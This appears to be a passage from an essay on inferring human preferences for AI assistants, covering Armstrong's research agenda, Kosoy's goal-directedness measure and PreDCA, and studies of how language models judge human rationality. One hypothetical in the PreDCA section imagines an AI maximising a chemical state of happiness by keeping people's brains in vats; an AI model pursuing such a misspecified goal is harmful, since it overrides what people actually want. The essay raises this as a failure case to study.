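Differences between people matter here as much as differences between theories. Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify almost half of their participants. Of these, about 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke one only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. An assistant that corrected every violation would override the considered wishes of about half of this group, while correcting none would leave about a quarter with choices they regard as mistakes.

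The remaining disagreements are mostly about risk, waiting, and how far a choice may depend on how the options are presented, and they can involve large sums. Suppose a woman earning €3,000 a month would save 10% of it if she decided in January for the whole year, but only 2% if she decided each payday. The difference is €240 a month, or €86,400 over 30 years before interest. Bernheim and Rangel's method does not rank the two rates, while Gabaix and Laibson's account supports the January decision. But if she has learned not to trust her pension fund, she may have good reason to prefer the payday decision.

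## Learning values while the debate about rationality stays open

Kokotajlo expects that people will need to debate what rationality is before an AI can learn what they want. But an assistant can correct a wrong date in someone's calendar without a theory of rationality, so engineers might be able to start before anyone settles the debate. Several researchers have proposed ways to do this, but every proposal contains some judgement about when people are making mistakes.

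### Short assumptions that pick out long rewards

A *normative assumption* favours some compatible pairs over others for reasons that can't come from observation. Armstrong argues that such an assumption can be much simpler than the reward it picks out, just as the short phrase "the book on the top shelf" can refer to a very long book.

His example is a program that reads an agent's source code and looks for two parts. The first part takes in a history of events and returns a number. The second takes in the first part and the history, and returns an action. If the program can confirm that the agent always acts by running the second part on the first, it returns the first part as the agent's reward. Otherwise it returns a reward of 0. No program can make this check for all possible code, but one can make it for a lot of code that engineers have written clearly. The checking program might be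 a page long even if the reward is millions of lines long.

Many chess programs have roughly this structure, with a function that scores positions and a search that uses the scores. Armstrong's program would return the scoring function and ignore the degenerate pairs, because nobody wrote them into the code. But if the scoring function only counts pieces, as a rough guide to who will win, a machine that maximised it would collect pieces instead of trying to win. The sign could also be wrong. If an engineer wrote a list of penalties and a search that minimises them, Armstrong's program would find the same structure and return the penalties as the reward. To avoid this, it needs a further rule that agents seek high numbers, which is a small judgement about rationality.

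Armstrong says that this program would return 0 for a human brain. He wants a longer version that works on people, and it could include many facts about human minds because it wouldn't have to work on anything else. Suppose it took 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. That length could make the intended pair very unlikely under a simplicity prior, but people who knew what to write could type it in a few minutes. A simple normative assumption can therefore succeed where Occam's razor fails, if someone can work out what it should be.

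Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. They think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. The assumption excludes the negated greedy pair, because nobody who used her mind well would always choose what she liked least. It also excludes the zero reward if people avoid needless effort, since a person with nothing to gain wouldn't train for races. But it doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because someone who wants to do exactly what she does is already choosing perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an observer must also assume limits on what people can want.

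One approach would give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. If a runner spends ten minutes on Sunday planning her runs and two seconds each evening reaching for the remote control, the plan would count for more. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that the evening choice is the mistake.

### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong explained his 2019 plan for finding people's preferences in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He assumes that people's preferences are in their mental models, where they picture outcomes and mark them as good or bad. Someone going to the cinema might picture watching the film with and without a friend, and prefer to have the friend there. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference* because the mental model leaves out nearly everything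 else in the world.

He trusts these marks more than what people do or say. When people lie, he argues, they usually know that their words differ from what they think. The marks would exclude the degenerate pairs. A person with a reward of 0 would have no reason to mark anything as good or bad, one with the greedy pair's reward would approve of everything she did, and one with the negated reward would disapprove of everything she did. But neuroscientists can't yet find these marks in a brain.

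The second part of the plan is to combine the partial preferences into a single utility function. Suppose that at lunchtime the runner pictures her evening and rates running 1 point better than television. At seven o'clock she pictures the cold and rates television 2 points better than running. When the ratings are added, television comes out ahead by 1 point. But she may also wish that her tired self had less influence. Armstrong calls a preference about preferences a *meta-preference* and lets it change the weights. If the evening rating counts for only a quarter as much, running comes out ahead by 0.5 points.

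People won't have meta-preferences about everything, so Armstrong adds default rules so that the process always reaches an answer. These rules add together preferences about the world, such as wanting a country to be richer. They treat preferences about one's own identity more carefully, because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose someone wants to be honest and loyal, and one plan scores 10 for being honest and 0 for being loyal, while another scores 4 for each. Simple addition favours the first plan by 10 to 8, but a rule that protects every identity preference from a large loss could favour the second.

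Armstrong chose this messy procedure over reflective equilibrium because he worries about losing things that people value, since the easiest way to make preferences consistent is to have very few of them. He would rather keep contradictory preferences and compromise between them, but someone who thinks that reflection reveals what a person really wants would disagree. An engineer can therefore build something from the plan, but doing so means accepting Armstrong's answer to part of the debate about rationality.

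Charlie Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for learning values, but thought too many of its parts were designed by hand. Image recognition improved when engineers stopped designing features themselves and trained much larger models, and he suspected that something similar might be true of learning values. He also thought much of the difficulty was hidden in finding the partial preferences, because the AI has to work out what a person was picturing as well as which option she preferred. He trusted meta-preferences even less, since people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

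A larger model would not be enough on its own. Steiner pointed out that training a model only to predict people pushes it towards finer physical detail, while human values appear at a level between biology and population statistics. A commenter also objected that people tend to reject values that others impose on them, perhaps especially when nobody can understand how a large model reached its conclusions.

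### Measuring how goal-directed a person is

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to tell from behaviour whether an agent has goals. A policy counts as goal-directed if matching its success is much harder than stating the goal. More exactly, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

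C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here C measures complexity, including length, running time and memory, and "as well" refers to expected utility according to U and ζ. The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from a simplicity prior, ζ₀. Without that term, an observer could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent expects a terrible outcome from doing anything else.

Suppose a chess player's policy has a complexity of 3,000 bits, stating the goal of winning takes 2,000, and the simplest program that wins as often as she does takes 2,300. Ignoring the beliefs, the measure gives these results with some invented figures:

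| Goal | Complexity of the goal | Simplest policy that does at least as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 2,000 | 2,300 | 300 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Making exactly the moves she makes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Avoiding the moves she makes | 3,000 | 10 | −2,990 |
| Losing | 2,000 | 10 | −1,990 |

The zero reward scores low because every policy does equally well under it. The reward for following her policy scores low because it is as complex as the policy. The last two rows score low because resigning at once avoids her moves and loses the game. The measure therefore excludes all three degenerate pairs and distinguishes winning from losing.

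A commenter objected that any policy can be described as maximising some reward with only a small amount of extra code. Kosoy replied that this isn't enough to count as goal-directed on her measure. The goal has to be much simpler than the policy, so a description of the goal that is even slightly longer than the policy is too long.

Under this measure, the chess player's games are still evidence that she wants to win, despite her blunders, because her results are hard to match. Failing at something simple is different. If the runner wants to run every day, the very short policy "run every day" achieves that goal better than she does, so her timetable is no evidence that she has it. The same is true of the man who wants to stop smoking, since the short policy of never buying cigarettes would satisfy that wish better than he does. Adding "and not to smoke" to a longer list of his aims would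 make the list more complex without making his success harder to match. The measure can be used to correct a person's mistakes at chess, but it would miss some of the goals that people most want help with.

Kosoy later included a similar idea in PreDCA, a proposed protocol in which an AI works out its user's utility function and then maximises it. The AI uses only what the user did before the AI existed, so it has no reason to change the user's behaviour to make the utility function easier to satisfy. It assigns each utility function a probability according to

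P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user).

A utility function is more probable if it is simple and if few policies would satisfy it as well as the user does. For example, if someone picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket, "pick red things" is a better explanation than a list of those four items in order.

PreDCA's result depends on the probability distribution used for random policies. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices between two options, and a 50-bit program can reproduce all of them. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy has a 2^(−1000) chance of matching them all. A reward for making exactly those choices would then get a weight of about 2^(−50)/2^(−1000) = 2^950, far more than most sensible goals would get. If simpler policies are more likely, the chance of a match is about 2^(−50), so the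 weight is about 1. A goal that takes 20 bits to state, and that a random policy has a 2^(−40) chance of satisfying as well as the person does, would get a weight of 2^20, or about a million. PreDCA therefore needs a simplicity prior over policies as well as over goals.

Even then, people might not endorse the most probable utility function. A commenter compared happiness as a chemical state of the brain with the richer happiness that people would want on reflection. Most of what people do might serve both about equally well, but the chemical state is probably easier to describe. If its description is 50 bits shorter, PreDCA would favour it by about 10^15 to 1. An AI that maximised the chemical state might put everyone's brain in a vat and keep them in that state.

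It is also unclear whether only one goal fits a sufficiently intelligent policy. Kosoy conjectured that if two utility functions both make a policy look intelligent enough, then the best policy for one would be nearly the best for the other. If so, an AI could safely choose either one. But she later wrote that her formal version was probably false, though a different version might be true. Her measure is the best formal answer so far to the three degenerate pairs, but it avoids the debate about rationality by assuming that people are good at getting what they want.

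### Asking a model trained on human judgements

People often agree about who is making a mistake, and they have written a lot about it. A language model trained on their writing might already have learned those judgements, so engineers could ask it which explanation of the runner is reasonable. It probably wouldn't answer that she hates running and is trying to avoid it, because few people would describe her that way.

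Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models' judgements with people's. They used 47 examples of someone choosing between groups of sweets, and asked how strongly each choice suggested a preference for one particular sweet. For instance, choosing that sweet over two others together suggests a strong preference. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, or at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets.

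The same model, GPT-4o, was much worse at predicting what people do. Liu and colleagues asked it to predict people's choices in problems from a set of nearly 10,000 about gambles. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. Its predictions were slightly closer to people's choices when the researchers told it that the players were monkeys.

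Other models make a similar mistake, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. Researchers from the Higher School of Economics and the University of Lausanne tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a game in which players guess a number between 0 and 100 and try to anticipate everyone else's guesses. The models overestimated how strategic people are.

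GPT-4o's high correlation with human judgement is therefore not clearly a good sign. People also interpret each other's choices as rational, so the model has learned to do the same. Assuming rationality would be enough to exclude the negated pairs, but an assistant that relied on this assumption might conclude that the smoker simply likes cigarettes. However, nothing in the sweets task suggested that anyone had made a mistake, and people judge a stranger's choice of sweets differently from a friend's failed attempt to stop smoking.

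*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish what someone values from the superficial features of what they choose. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who explain the options carefully, and by coincidence these doctors all work in family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient would recommend any doctor who explains things well, including a specialist.

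In the test, the researchers showed a model 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices, in which a value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, a user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the writing styles and asked which option the user would choose. On average, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Telling them to look for the value helped, but not enough to reach 50%, and larger models did slightly worse. People who read definitions of values and superficial preferences could tell them apart 70% of the time, or 90% for the features that the researchers chose for the benchmark.

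The models may have done badly partly because Ashkinaze and colleagues told them to name an option and write nothing else. In the test with sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when it answered without reasoning. *From Weights to Words* (2026) similarly reports that models give reasonable explanations when asked to put the reasons for someone's choice into words, but can generalise in strange ways when trained directly on choices. So it may be safer to have a model write down what someone appears to want, and let that person check it, than to rely on the model's predictions.

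Models can also learn people's inconsistencies. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models to estimate whether a man or a woman was more likely to be a doctor, given facts such as who had performed surgery. Like people, the models combined the evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires. But when a hypothetical person reasoned the same way, the models judged that person's competence and morality even more harshly than people do.

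The models judged the person less competent as well as less moral. One could defend the lower moral rating, because a correct estimate can still be offensive to voice, but it is hard to see how correct reasoning shows incompetence. An engineer who used these models to decide which human judgements are mistakes would end up labelling good reasoning as bad. Matching human judgement is therefore a different aim from getting rationality right, and someone has to choose between them when they conflict.

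Some researchers give language models a smaller role. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a model read a description of a situation and write a small simulation of it. A separate program then worked backwards from a character's movements to their goals, beliefs and costs. The program's inferences matched people's judgements better than the answers GPT-4o and o3 gave when asked directly. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) also used explicit planning, but without a language model. It inferred what someone stacking blocks was trying to do, and reports a correlation of 0.88 with the inferences of 60 people. But Ying and colleagues assume Boltzmann rationality, so their method would treat five evenings of television as strong evidence that the runner wants to rest.

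Developers have since replaced most of the language models in these tests, and newer models may do better. Developers would still have to decide whose judgements a model should match, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake. If 70% of the writers in its training data would say that the runner is being lazy and 30% that she deserves a rest, a model that reproduces the majority view would treat her as lazy, whether or not she agrees.

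### Acting where the standards agree

An assistant could instead keep several standards and act only when they all support the action. Someone who trusts the runner's considered judgement may conclude that she wants to run on weekdays, while someone who thinks her habits suit her circumstances may conclude that she wants to rest after work. Both accounts imply that she wants to run on Saturday.

The table shows how much better or worse off she would be each week than with an assistant that does nothing. When she can cancel the partner, suppose she keeps two of the five bookings if she wants to run and cancels all five if she wants to rest. Each cancellation makes her 0.1 worse off.

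| What the assistant does | If she wants to run | If she wants to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong date that would make her miss Saturday's run | +1 | +1 |
| Books a partner on weekdays, whom she can cancel | +2 | −0.5 |
| Books a partner on weekdays, whom she can't cancel | +5 | −5 |
| Throws away her running shoes | −1 | −1 |

The rule permits the first action and forbids the other three. Forbidding the third and fourth is sensible, but the second could help her a lot and would do little harm. If the assistant could assign probabilities to the two accounts, it should book the partner whenever the chance that she wants to run is above 20%, since 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5. But this calculation assumes that a unit of reward means the same thing in both accounts, which the standards don't establish.

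The rule also favours whatever arrangement already exists. Suppose someone had booked a running partner for every weekday before the assistant arrived. Cancelling the bookings would be worse for her if she wants to run, so an assistant following the rule would leave them in place. Two assistants with the same information about her could keep opposite timetables for years if they started with different ones.

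Engineers also have to decide which accounts to include. If they add the negated account, on which she would rather never run, even correcting the date on Saturday becomes controversial. If they include only accounts on which she wants to run, the assistant can book the partner five times a week. Using several standards makes the debate about rationality less urgent, but people still have to agree on which views should count.

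Armstrong has worked on getting an AI to generate the candidates itself. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a program that earns rewards for pictures of smiling people. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" on it, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Once the program detects that it can change the words without changing the faces, it should produce two candidate rewards, one for smiles and one for the word "happy".

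Armstrong uses the example of an image with one handwritten digit above another. To people, the two digits are the natural candidates for classifying the image, but many other features fit the training data equally well, such as the upper left curve of either digit. He found that further, unlabelled images could show which features occur separately and so which candidates are worth considering. Similarly, the runner's tiredness and her evenings of television might always occur together until she goes on holiday. If she then runs every evening, the assistant learns that she doesn't want to rest every weekday, though it still doesn't know whether she wants to run when she is tired.

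Armstrong doesn't think one of the candidates has to be the true one. He told AXRP that human values have no true essence for an AI to discover, so nobody can prove in advance whether extending them to new situations will succeed. As an encouraging example, he notes that the people who wrote that all men are created equal did not intend women to vote, but later generations extended the principle to include them.

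Armstrong is more worried about situations for which people have no preferences yet. If a dubious politician wins an election and begins to act like a dictator, citizens may not know whether to resist or wait for the next election, because the situation resembles both tyranny and ordinary democracy. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued for avoiding futures in which people's moral categories break down, since he thinks those futures are more likely to be very bad than very good. This precaution is reasonable, but it is less useful to someone like the smoker, whose preferences conflict even in a familiar situation.

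Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would represent some conflicts as gaps in a person's preferences. An assistant could assign each option a range of values instead of a single number, and conclude that one option is better only if its whole range is above the other's. If running is worth between 0 and 3 to the runner and television between 1 and 2, the assistant would leave the choice to her. This avoids inventing a precise preference that she doesn't have. But it helps her less than a correct answer would, and the width of the ranges depends on which of her choices the engineer treated as mistakes.

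### Doing without a reward function

The assistant might not need to separate wants from mistakes. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, people act by completing patterns learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. The theory doesn't use rewards or preferences, and they argue that Occam's razor favours it because it makes fewer assumptions than reward-based theories to explain the same behaviour.

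If they are right, the simplest account of the runner contains no reward function for an observer to find. But they call their theory simpler because it has fewer basic assumptions, which is different from being a shorter program. Any program containing something like a language model would be very long. Their argument is therefore weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity, though it makes the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis harder to take for granted.

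An engineer who accepted the theory could build an assistant that does what people normally do. The assistant would never have to choose between compatible pairs, so it would exclude none of them. But like any imitator, it would repeat people's mistakes, and it might copy the wrong people. What a careful nurse would do and what a tired nurse usually does are both human behaviour, so the engineer would need a standard for choosing between them.

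Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant follow the standards of its social role. A personal trainer should encourage a client to keep her appointments, while a secretary should keep the diary her employer asked for. People can agree on how a trainer or a secretary should behave even if they disagree about what rationality is. They can also disagree about what the runner really wants, because the assistant's duties don't depend on the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They would use learned reward functions only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

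Basing assistants on human roles seems to be the most practical way to make them useful while the debate continues, since people have long relied on trainers, secretaries and doctors without settling it. But the standards of each role include judgements about when people are making mistakes. Trainers push their clients partly because they believe people who skip a session usually regret it. A doctor has to decide when a patient is too confused to refuse treatment. Roles also give less guidance when the assistant can do something that no person in the role could, such as predict every excuse a runner will make next month.

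Some of the standards would be hard to write down. Leibo and colleagues distinguish *explicit norms*, such as laws, from *implicit norms*, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. A contract could allow the assistant to remind the runner once a day, but it could not specify what tone of voice would turn a reminder into nagging. The assistant would have to learn this from examples of human behaviour, which again raises the question of which examples to copy.

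Another approach is for an AI to protect people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, so that it doesn't need to know which goal is theirs. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops such an objective, but the AI still needs a model of how people pursue each possible goal. The paper suggests modeling people as sometimes acting out of habit and otherwise following the Boltzmann formula.

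Suppose the runner watches television out of habit on 80% of weekday evenings. On the other 20%, she picks the option she wants 73% of the time. If she wants to run, she will run on only about 15% of evenings, but if she wants to rest, she will rest on about 95%. Now suppose booking a running partner, whom she can cancel, reduces the share of habitual evenings to 30%. She would then run on about 51% of evenings if she wanted to run, and rest on about 81% if she wanted to rest. The partner makes it much easier for her to run and only slightly harder for her to rest, so an AI that wanted to keep both goals within her reach would probably book one.

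If the AI assumed she never acted out of habit, she would get what she wanted 73% of the time in either case, and a partner would add nothing. Someone still has to decide whether her evenings on the sofa are a habit or a choice, even though the AI doesn't have to decide whether she wants to run.
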